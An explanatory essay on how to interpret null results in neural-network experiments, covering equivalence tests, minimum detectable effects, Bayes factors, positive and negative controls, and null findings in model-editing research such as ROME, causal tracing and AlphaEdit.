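When a parameter can affect the readout but an experiment finds no effect, the effect may be absent or the experiment may have been too weak to detect it. Statistics can show which effect sizes the data rule out. Experiments also need controls, because a broken script can give a precise estimate of zero.

### Why a large p-value is not evidence of absence

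Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and measures how much the loss rises on each of 100 prompts. The average rise is 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), with a standard error of 0.05. If the true effect were zero, the probability of an average at least this far from zero (the p-value) would be 0.84, so this result would be unsurprising.

The data are also unsurprising if ablating the head really raises the loss by 0.05 nats. With this standard error, an effect of that size would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 17% of the time.

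A second experiment finds the same average with a standard error of 0.015. Its p-value is 0.50, which looks like weaker evidence for "no effect" than the first experiment's 0.84, even though the second experiment is far more precise.

This mistake is common. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against the same inference when developers claim that a compressed model is as good as the original, because a small enough test set will not reveal any difference.

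Very large experiments have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, uses more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant.

### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. In a two-sided 5% test, an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true effect therefore has to be

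$$\text{MDE}=(1.96+0.84)\,\text{SE}=2.8\,\text{SE}$$

for 80% of experiments to find it. This is 0.14 nats for the first experiment and 0.042 for the second. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many prompts.

The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning an experiment, but it isn't an upper bound on the effect once the results are in. Harms and Lakens (2018) explain in *Making 'null effects' informative* that researchers used to treat it as one and that equivalence tests have replaced this practice. Suppose the second experiment had given an estimate of 0.028, with a p-value of 0.06 and a 90% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.053. Because the interval includes 0.05, a researcher could not conclude that the true effect is below 0.05, even though the minimum detectable effect is 0.042.

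*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which uses the same multiplier of 2.8, reports a non-significant effect of −0.088 standard deviations, with a minimum detectable effect of 0.144. The data ruled out only effects of 0.174 or more.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts with a margin $\Delta$, the smallest effect that would matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out effects of $-\Delta$ or lower, and the other whether they rule out effects of $+\Delta$ or higher. For an estimate $\hat\theta$, the test statistics are

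$$z_L=\frac{\hat\theta+\Delta}{\text{SE}},\qquad z_U=\frac{\hat\theta-\Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

At the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect is within the margin if $z_L$ is above 1.645 and $z_U$ is below −1.645. With small samples, a t-distribution replaces the normal distribution and the cutoffs are slightly farther from zero.

With a margin of 0.05 nats, the second experiment gives $z_L=0.06/0.015=4.0$ and $z_U=-0.04/0.015=-2.67$. Both values pass, so the data rule out effects of 0.05 nats or more in either direction. The first experiment gives 1.2 and −0.8, and neither passes.

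Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same result. The level is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. Running two tests requires no correction because both have to succeed.

Combining an ordinary significance test with an equivalence test gives four possible outcomes, as Lakens describes. The table shows them for an equivalence margin of 0.05, using a 95% interval to test for a difference from zero.

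| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | −0.015 to 0.035 | −0.019 to 0.039 | No effect as large as the margin |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.072 to 0.092 | −0.088 to 0.108 | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.028 | 0.010 to 0.030 | A real effect, smaller than the margin |
| 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.055 to 0.105 | 0.051 to 0.109 | An effect larger than the margin |

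The first experiment could not have passed, because its 90% interval extends 0.082 on each side of the estimate and would not fit inside the margin even if the estimate were exactly zero. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires a margin of about 2.93 standard errors, which here means a standard error of 0.017. Reaching that standard error takes about 860 prompts if the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

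An equivalence test can succeed with a margin smaller than the minimum detectable effect, because an estimate near zero rules out effects beyond about 1.645 standard errors. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) reports both the margin and the minimum detectable effect for a comparison of three methods. With 100 samples per method, the comparison could detect a shift of 0.00127 in reconstruction loss with 80% power, and all its 90% confidence intervals lay within the margin of ±0.001.

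### Justifying the margin

The choice of margin can determine the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of routing designs by their loss. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03.

To show that the measurement could detect a difference, the paper tested a different kind of router, whose loss was 0.033 lower than the best design's (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). This difference is clearly not zero, but the paper also reports results for a margin of 0.05, at which this router would have counted as equivalent too.

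Lakens recommends setting the margin before collecting data, ideally based on a theory or a cost-benefit analysis. Without either, researchers can use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. For example, with 100 people in each of two groups, the margin would be about 0.41 standard deviations. A weak experiment then gets a wide margin, so anyone reporting the conclusion has to report the margin too.

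For a neural network, the margin can be set relative to the effect of a comparable component. If ablating a head with a known role raises the loss by 0.5 nats, and the tested head's effect falls within a margin of 0.05 nats, then its effect is less than a tenth as large. The margin can also be based on measurement variation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe with a margin of 0.03, twice a tolerance of 0.015 based on its own data.

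If nobody set a margin in advance, the researcher can still report the smallest margin that the data would support:

$$|\hat\theta|+1.645\,\text{SE}$$

This figure is 0.035 nats for the second experiment and 0.092 for the first. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports its results this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such figures exclusion bounds because they cover only the effects that the data rule out, and the remaining ones may still be large enough to matter. For this reason, it treats one result with a bound of ±0.427 as inconclusive.

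### What counts as an independent sample

All these calculations depend on the standard error, which will be too small if the researcher counts related measurements as independent. Suppose an experiment uses 2,000 prompts, made by paraphrasing each of 200 questions ten times. If the effects on two paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

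$$1+(10-1)\times0.5=5.5$$

The 2,000 prompts then provide only as much information as about 364 independent ones. A standard error calculated as 0.015 should have been 0.035, and the 90% interval for an estimate of 0.01 widens to −0.048 to 0.068, which changes the result from equivalent to inconclusive.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* handles this with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related items instead of single trials.

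Repeated runs of the same model on the same questions may add almost no information. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools instead of reasoning at length, compared conditions over three runs that differed only because the server wasn't fully deterministic. The runs varied so little that one difference between conditions came out at more than 30 standard deviations, which the paper warns against reading as an ordinary effect size. The paper also calls one of its equivalence results only suggestive until someone runs a paired test on the 5,000 individual questions.

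Testing the original and ablated models on the same prompts helps because pairing their losses removes the variation between prompts. If losses vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and the two models' losses have a correlation of 0.99, the difference on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.28 nats. With separate prompts for each model, the standard deviation would be 2.83 nats, and the experiment would need 100 times as many prompts per model for the same precision.

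The right unit also depends on the claim. A sample of prompts can support a claim about one trained model on similar prompts, but a claim about a training method needs several training runs, and a claim about language models in general needs several models. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* first averaged over seeds within each of ten models, then used the ten averages as its sample.

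In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two training runs of the same design with different seeds differed in loss by 0.013, and the 95% interval excluded zero. A comparison of two designs with one run each could therefore show a difference, or miss a real one, because of the seeds alone.

### What a Bayes factor adds

An equivalence test can rule out large effects, but it can't favour an effect of exactly zero over one of 0.001. A Bayes factor compares exactly zero with a specified alternative by dividing the probability of the data under each:

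$$\text{BF}_{01}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no effect})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{alternative})}$$

The alternative has to specify how likely different effect sizes are. If it gives them a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the Bayes factor is

$$\text{BF}_{01}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{SE}^2+\tau^2}{\text{SE}^2}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{\hat\theta^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\text{SE}^2}-\frac{1}{\text{SE}^2+\tau^2}\right)\right]$$

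For an estimate of 0.01 nats, the results are as follows.

| Alternative | Standard error 0.015 | Standard error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of around 0.05 nats ($\tau=0.05$) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Effects of around 0.5 nats ($\tau=0.5$) | 27 | 9.9 |

The imprecise experiment gives a Bayes factor of 9.9 in favour of no effect when the alternative is an effect of around half a nat. The data count against effects that large, but they hardly distinguish zero from 0.05 nats. A Bayes factor is therefore uninformative unless the researcher also reports the alternative and explains why it is plausible.

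Harms and Lakens show how an equivalence test and a Bayes factor can differ on the same data. In their imaginary trial of meditation for back pain, the equivalence test ruled out effects of 9 mm or more on a 100 mm pain scale. The Bayes factor, using an alternative based on earlier treatments, was only 2.95 in favour of no effect. It also has to be combined with prior beliefs, so someone who already thought "no effect" four times as likely as the alternative would now think it about 12 times as likely.

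### Positive controls

If the script edited the wrong copy of the model, testing more prompts would only narrow the interval around zero. A positive control can reveal the error because it runs an intervention with a known effect through the same pipeline.

The control should act at the same site as the main intervention, since a hook may work in one layer and fail in another, or later layers may compensate more for a change at one site than at another. It should use the same readout, because a control that changes the logits doesn't show whether accuracy would have changed. Its effect should also be about as large as the one the researcher wants to rule out. Detecting a 3-nat rise in loss from removing a whole layer doesn't show that the experiment could detect a rise of 0.05 nats.

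*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether features from sparse autoencoders do what their labels suggest. It trained autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. It then removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream and calculated

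$$S=\frac{d}{\text{SE}(d)},\qquad d=r_{\text{token}}-r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{token}}$ is the rise in loss at positions where the labelled token comes next, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the rise elsewhere. The label had support if $S$ was above 1.96 and $r_{\text{token}}$ was positive.

The positive control replaced the feature with the gradient of the labelled token's logit, a direction that should strongly affect the prediction of that token. The control had the wrong sign when removing this direction hurt predictions of the labelled token less than predictions of other tokens.

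| Setting | Features with support | Positive control detected | Positive control with wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |

A null result for a feature in layer 8 of Pythia-410M is hard to interpret because the positive control didn't have its intended effect there. Its 7% detection rate therefore doesn't measure how often the test misses a real effect. The test can detect some effects in that layer, since it supported 42% of the features, but nobody knows how many of the other 58% have effects that it missed. Finding out would take a different positive control that reliably affects the labelled token in that layer.

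Null results in Pythia-160M are more informative. In layer 4, the test detected 79% of the controls but supported only 24% of the features, so low sensitivity alone is unlikely to explain why so few features were supported. However, a feature may affect its token much less than the gradient direction does, and the test could miss smaller effects more often.

The paper relies on the control only in the two settings where fewer than 10% of controls had the wrong sign, and reports a combined detection rate of 90% across those settings. It acknowledges that this rate depends on how the settings were selected, because the same score determined both which settings qualified and which controls counted as detected.

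A null result also applies only to the intervention tested. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, they found support for 100 of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test. This test had no matched controls, so some of those results may reflect a general disturbance. Another 191 of the 600 selected features could not be tested because their tokens were too rare in the test text. The researchers left them out of the percentages because counting them as failures would have treated missing data as null results.

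Positive controls can fail, as Reblitz-Richardson found when known moral directions scored below the threshold for random ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a similar failure in an audit of a tool that tracks how a model's reasoning moves between interpretations of a problem. The tool barely distinguished real reasoning from scrambled versions, with scores of 0.52 to 0.59 where 0.5 is chance. But the positive control, two separate solutions joined together, scored only 0.39. The researchers had run the tool with a smaller language model than its developers used, so they called the audit inconclusive rather than concluding that the tool was at fault.

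### When the controls pass but the study is too small

An experiment can detect a large effect in its positive control and still have almost no chance of detecting a smaller effect. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, found this in their own study of emotional responses to sound. They tested whether the brain recordings of 31 listeners predicted each listener's ratings of music. Of 248 tests, nine were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.4 expected by chance.

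The controls suggested that the measurements were good. Brain signals drift during a session, so a working pipeline should predict from them when each trial took place. It did so for 29 of the 31 listeners, with an average correlation of 0.57. Removing eye-movement artefacts had raised the number of listeners for whom this worked from 26 to 29, while the number of significant results for the ratings fell from 13 to nine. The pipeline seemed to have become more sensitive and still detected no effect.

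Zhang and Yao then generated artificial data with the same structure as the recordings, added relationships of known strength, and ran the same analysis. With about 30 trials per listener, the analysis detected a correlation of 0.40 only 10% to 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have taken 314 trials. They concluded that the results for individual listeners were uninformative about correlations below about 0.5.

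They also checked this with real data from 75 other people, using the brain's response to a tone, which was clearly present in the group average. They detected the response in 96% of people with 240 tones per person, but in only 53% with 30 tones.

The same check is easy to run on a neural network because collecting more data usually takes only computing time. A researcher can weaken a positive control until its effect, measured on a very large set of prompts, is about the size of the margin. The researcher can then repeatedly draw samples as large as the one in the main experiment and count how often the pipeline detects that effect.

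### Negative controls and interventions of matched size

A negative control shows what the pipeline outputs when there is no relevant effect. The simplest control replaces every activation with itself, which reveals the noise floor. A stricter control disturbs the network as much as the main intervention does, but without that intervention's specific content.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gave each feature three matched controls from the same layer, with similar activity but different labels. It tested these controls on the original feature's token and found support for only 0.5% of them, compared with 45% of the features. General damage from removing an active feature therefore can't explain most of the positive results.

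*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses matched interventions to find out what ablation measures. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence step by step. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ adds a disturbance $\Delta=\bar x-x$ to the residual stream. This removes what the block computed, but it also shifts the stream at that point by the size of $\Delta$, and the shift alone may cause errors.

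To separate the two, Kousar and Zia added the same disturbance with its coordinates shuffled. If $\Pi$ is the shuffle, then

$$\lVert\Pi\Delta\rVert=\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

so the shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches the block's content. They defined the content effect as the accuracy after the shuffled disturbance minus the accuracy after the real ablation, and measured it on 50,000 images. The table gives results for the smallest of three MambaVision models, in percentage points.

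| Intervention | Accuracy lost, real ablation | Accuracy lost, shuffled | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block L2B4, the most damaging to ablate | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| Block L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| Average over all 12 blocks | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.016 |

An ordinary ablation study would have ranked L2B4 as the most important block. But a meaningless disturbance of the same size did at least as much damage, so the ranking mostly reflects how fragile the network is at that point.

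The 90% interval for the average content effect was −0.044 to +0.016, inside a margin of ±0.10. Kousar and Zia set the margin after a pilot but before the main runs, and justified it by the variation between shuffles of the same block (a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points). The result applies only to the average, since effects in opposite directions can cancel. For L3B3, the content effect was significant and larger than the margin.

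As positive controls, they ran the same test on two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. The real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than the shuffled one in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point worse in Swin-T, so the method can detect content effects. But ablating a block in those models did much more damage overall, which makes a fixed margin harder to meet. Relative to the damage, the content effects in the small MambaVision model (0.20) were close to those in Swin-T (0.24) and far below those in DeiT-Small (0.91).

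A single random intervention is a poor control. In Swin-T's first block, one shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32. Matching the total size of the disturbance may not be enough either, because shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried randomly flipping signs, which keeps the size of every coordinate. In MambaVision, this gave nearly the same average as shuffling. Sign flipping is a weaker control, though, because it leaves about half the coordinates unchanged.

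An unsuitable average can also hide a content effect. Kousar and Zia found a content effect of 0.23 points on larger images when they recalculated the average outputs for those images. When they used the averages from smaller images instead, the effect was −0.005, because the mismatch added the same kind of disturbance to the real and shuffled versions.

The null result for single blocks did not extend to groups. Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, while shuffled disturbances to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8, even when all blocks within a stage shared the same shuffle. The difference of 12.8 points is a content effect that testing one block at a time could not have revealed.

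## Null results in model editing

Researchers often use model editing to change a single fact in a model, for example to make it place the Space Needle in Paris. They have reported two kinds of null result. In one, the layer where a fact seems to be stored doesn't predict where an edit will succeed. In the other, an edit leaves the model's other knowledge unchanged. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers measured success and damage.

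### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for locating facts, and ROME, a method for changing them. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that alters the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. For example, adding noise to "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown" usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The researcher then restores one activation to its value from the run without noise and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises.

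Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of the feed-forward blocks peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

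ROME writes a new fact into one of these blocks. It treats the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, here called $W$, as a memory that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. An optimiser then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

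where $C=KK^{\top}$ and the columns of $K$ are keys from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$, so the edited matrix returns exactly the new value for that key.

The factor $C^{-1}$ shifts the change away from directions that are common in ordinary text. Suppose keys have two coordinates, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the edit should raise a single output by 1 for $k_*=(1,1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,1)$ and the update is $(0.2,0.8)$. The output rises by 0.2 for the key $(1,0)$ and by 0.8 for $(0,1)$. Without $C^{-1}$, it would rise by 0.5 for either key.

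Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert, and defined three scores that most later work uses:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score, or generalisation, is the same share on rewordings of the prompt.
- The neighbourhood score, or specificity, is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the original answer is still more likely than the new one.

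For ROME on GPT-2 XL, these scores were 100%, 96.4% and 75.4%, compared with 22.2%, 24.7% and 78.1% for the unedited model. Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens, and found that the edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, with a peak at layer 18. They took this agreement with causal tracing as evidence that the facts are stored there.

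### Locating a fact does not predict where to edit it

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing and editing also agree for individual facts. The experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completes correctly.

For each fact, they restored the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers and measured the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability that came back. On one prompt about the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If a restoration raised it to 0.47, the tracing effect would be about 0.51.

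They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, starting from the original model each time. Their main measure was the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak one. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, was −0.13. With 652 facts, the 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to −0.05, which excludes even a weak positive correlation. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

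Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all the layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

They found much the same with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset called zsRE, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in edit success, and layer and tracing effect together explained 92.9%. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one dataset or on facts being spread across many layers.

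### Scores near their ceiling

ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for tracing results, or any other property of the facts, to predict.

The last layer probably also accounts for most of the 94.7%. Suppose scores averaged 0.98 in each of the first eight layers and 0.30 in the last, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each layer. Layer would then explain about 95% of the variance, even though the choice among the first eight made no difference. The 94.7% is therefore weak evidence that the choice among the earlier layers matters.

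A fairer measure is the additional variance that tracing explains, divided by the variance that layer leaves unexplained. The last column below shows this ratio for edits that insert a new fact.

| Method and score | Explained by layer | Added by tracing | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite score | 94.7% | 0.1 points | About 2% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, rewrite score | 75.6% | 0.2 points | 0.8% |
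| MEMIT, rewrite score | 67.7% | 0.1 points | 0.3% |
| ROME, score on paraphrases | 27.9% | 2.4 points | 3.3% |

The ceiling exaggerates the contrast between 94.7% and 0.1 points, but it can't explain the weak relationship. Layer leaves 72% of the variance in paraphrase scores unexplained, and tracing still accounts for only 2.4 points of it. That amount is statistically significant, so the relationship isn't exactly zero, but this measure doesn't show its direction.

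A more direct test would weaken the edits, for example by stopping the optimiser early, until about half of them succeeded. Hase and colleagues instead tuned each method for high rewrite scores, with an upper limit of 99%.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing and editing results may also disagree because tracing restores a true answer after noise has removed it, while the usual edit inserts a false answer into a model that is working normally. Hase and colleagues tested this explanation with four variants that make the editing task more like tracing, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning on each.

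| Variant | What the edit does | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual edit) | Makes a false answer more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Makes the answer from the noised prompt more likely on the normal prompt | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Makes the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Makes the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
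| Fact forcing | Makes the true answer more likely on the noised prompt | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has the same input and target as causal tracing, and it gave the largest effect. For fine-tuning over five layers, the 3.2 points that tracing added were about 9% of the variance left unexplained by the choice of layer. This suggests that the mismatch between tracing and editing explains part of the null result. But tracing still had little predictive value when the tasks matched, and it added only 0.3 points for fact forcing with ROME. Success at erasing a fact, which seems most likely to depend on where the fact is stored, had almost no relationship to the tracing results.

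Even fact forcing differs from tracing, because tracing restores an activation that the model computed, whereas an edit can write any vector the optimiser finds.

### Many places to change the same answer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose layer 15 gives "Seattle" a lead of 4 over "Paris" in the logits. Tracing will point to layer 15. An edit at layer 6 that eventually adds 10 to the logit for "Paris" will still succeed, putting "Paris" ahead by 6, even though layer 15's contribution is unchanged. Overriding differs from the redundancy that hides the effects of ablations, because layer 6 didn't need to contain the fact beforehand.

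Their variants don't test this explanation, but it fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer can't show where the original fact was stored, and there is no reason to expect each fact's tracing results to show the best layer for editing it.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a standard steering vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same method often had no noticeable effect on 16 random heads, and the difference between selected and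 random heads was highly significant over 16 random draws.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the standard vector with an intervention trained to favour true answers over false ones. With this stronger intervention, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tested 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

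The earlier null result for random heads therefore reflected a weak intervention and didn't show that those heads couldn't change the answers. The experiment used one model and one behaviour, and truthfulness may differ from individual facts. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Even so, this is a clear case in which neither a successful edit nor a failed one provided evidence about location.

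Later work on factual edits gives mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits kept working well beyond the layers with strong tracing effects, as one would expect if many sites can produce the new answer. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the weak correlation in Dream isn't an artifact of tracing. These correlations are across layers, as in Meng and colleagues' work, so the high value for LLaDA doesn't contradict the null result for individual facts.

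The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 for three different prompts, and the Space Needle's at layer 14 or 18 for two. This dependence can't explain the result of Hase and colleagues, who used the same prompt to trace and edit each fact. But the examples, though few, cast doubt on the idea that a fact has a single layer to find.

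### What AlphaEdit guarantees

The other common null result is that an edit does no damage. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an editing method that makes this true by construction for a sample of facts.

Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to preserve, which Fang and colleagues take from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. An update $\Delta$ leaves the matrix's outputs for these keys unchanged if $\Delta K_0=0$. To find such updates, they compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ and keep those with an eigenvalue of zero. For any such vector $u$,

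$$0=u^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u=\lVert K_0^{\top}u\rVert^2$$

so $u$ is perpendicular to every preserved key. If $\hat U$ contains all these eigenvectors as columns, the matrix $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ satisfies $PK_0=0$, and therefore

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

for every $\Delta$. AlphaEdit chooses the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta PK_p\rVert^2$$

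where $K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the keys and values of the new facts and $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. The last term only discourages changes to earlier edits, so they don't have the same guarantee.

Suppose keys have three coordinates and the preserved keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Then $P$ keeps only the third coordinate, and an update of $(5,-2,4)$ becomes $(0,0,4)$. The output for both preserved keys stays the same, as it would for a random update or one a thousand times larger. Finding no change on these keys therefore shows only that the code computed the projection correctly.

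A third fact, outside the sample, has the key $(0,1,0.3)$, so its output changes by $0.3\times4=1.2$. Adding this key to the sample would prevent this change, but the three keys would then span the whole space, so $P$ would be zero and no edit would be possible.

In Llama-3 8B, keys have 14,336 coordinates, so with 100,000 varied keys, $K_0K_0^{\top}$ would normally have no eigenvalue of exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. With their formula, the squared components of all the sampled keys along each corresponding eigenvector add up to at most 0.01. The guarantee also depends on whether the code first divides $K_0K_0^{\top}$ by the number of keys, because the same cut-off would then allow a total 100,000 times larger.

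The guarantee also applies to keys rather than facts. Rewording a prompt can give the same fact a different key, and other tokens in the prompt have their own keys. Attention can carry a change at any of these keys to the answer.

### Tests on other facts and after many edits

Damage does appear on facts outside the sample. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B with the projection, the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT lowered it to 51.6%, so the projection helps, but a 22-point drop is not a null result.

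Specificity on zsRE barely changed, from 31.9% to 32.6%. The edits came from a different dataset, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Meng and colleagues had also already warned that this score is insensitive to damage. zsRE tests facts chosen almost at random, while an edit mostly affects facts about similar subjects. In their tests, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered the CounterFact neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%, but zsRE specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2%.

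Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
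| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Efficacy compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all knowledge of both would score about 50%. Specificity works the same way, and after 5,000 edits it was between 46.7% and 51.4% in all four models. An efficacy score of 49% is therefore more likely to mean that these models could no longer tell the two answers apart than that about half the edits worked.

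GPT-J's recovery to 97.8% is hard to explain, since the edits were cumulative. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an error in the evaluation. They suggest the drop at 5,000 edits may mean the edits had used up the directions $P$ leaves free, but they didn't measure this. Other tests also showed damage in Llama-3 8B. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits.

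Suresh and Hariharan also applied AlphaEdit to models that Fang and colleagues hadn't focused on. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8%, but not on Phi-3 or Gemma 2. For Phi-3, efficacy was 46.4% before the edits and 48.9% after, which they call an "algorithmic null result". They suggest the method fails on Phi-3 because the model stores several matrices as one.

Phi-3's efficacy of 46.4% before editing points to a problem that preceded the edits. An unedited model should usually prefer the true answer, and the other unedited models had efficacies between 8% and 22%. Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost the same probability. Either the evaluation was wrong or the model didn't know these facts, so the experiment can't show whether the edits would have worked. The edits did have some effect, because accuracy on zsRE fell from 2.2% to exactly zero.

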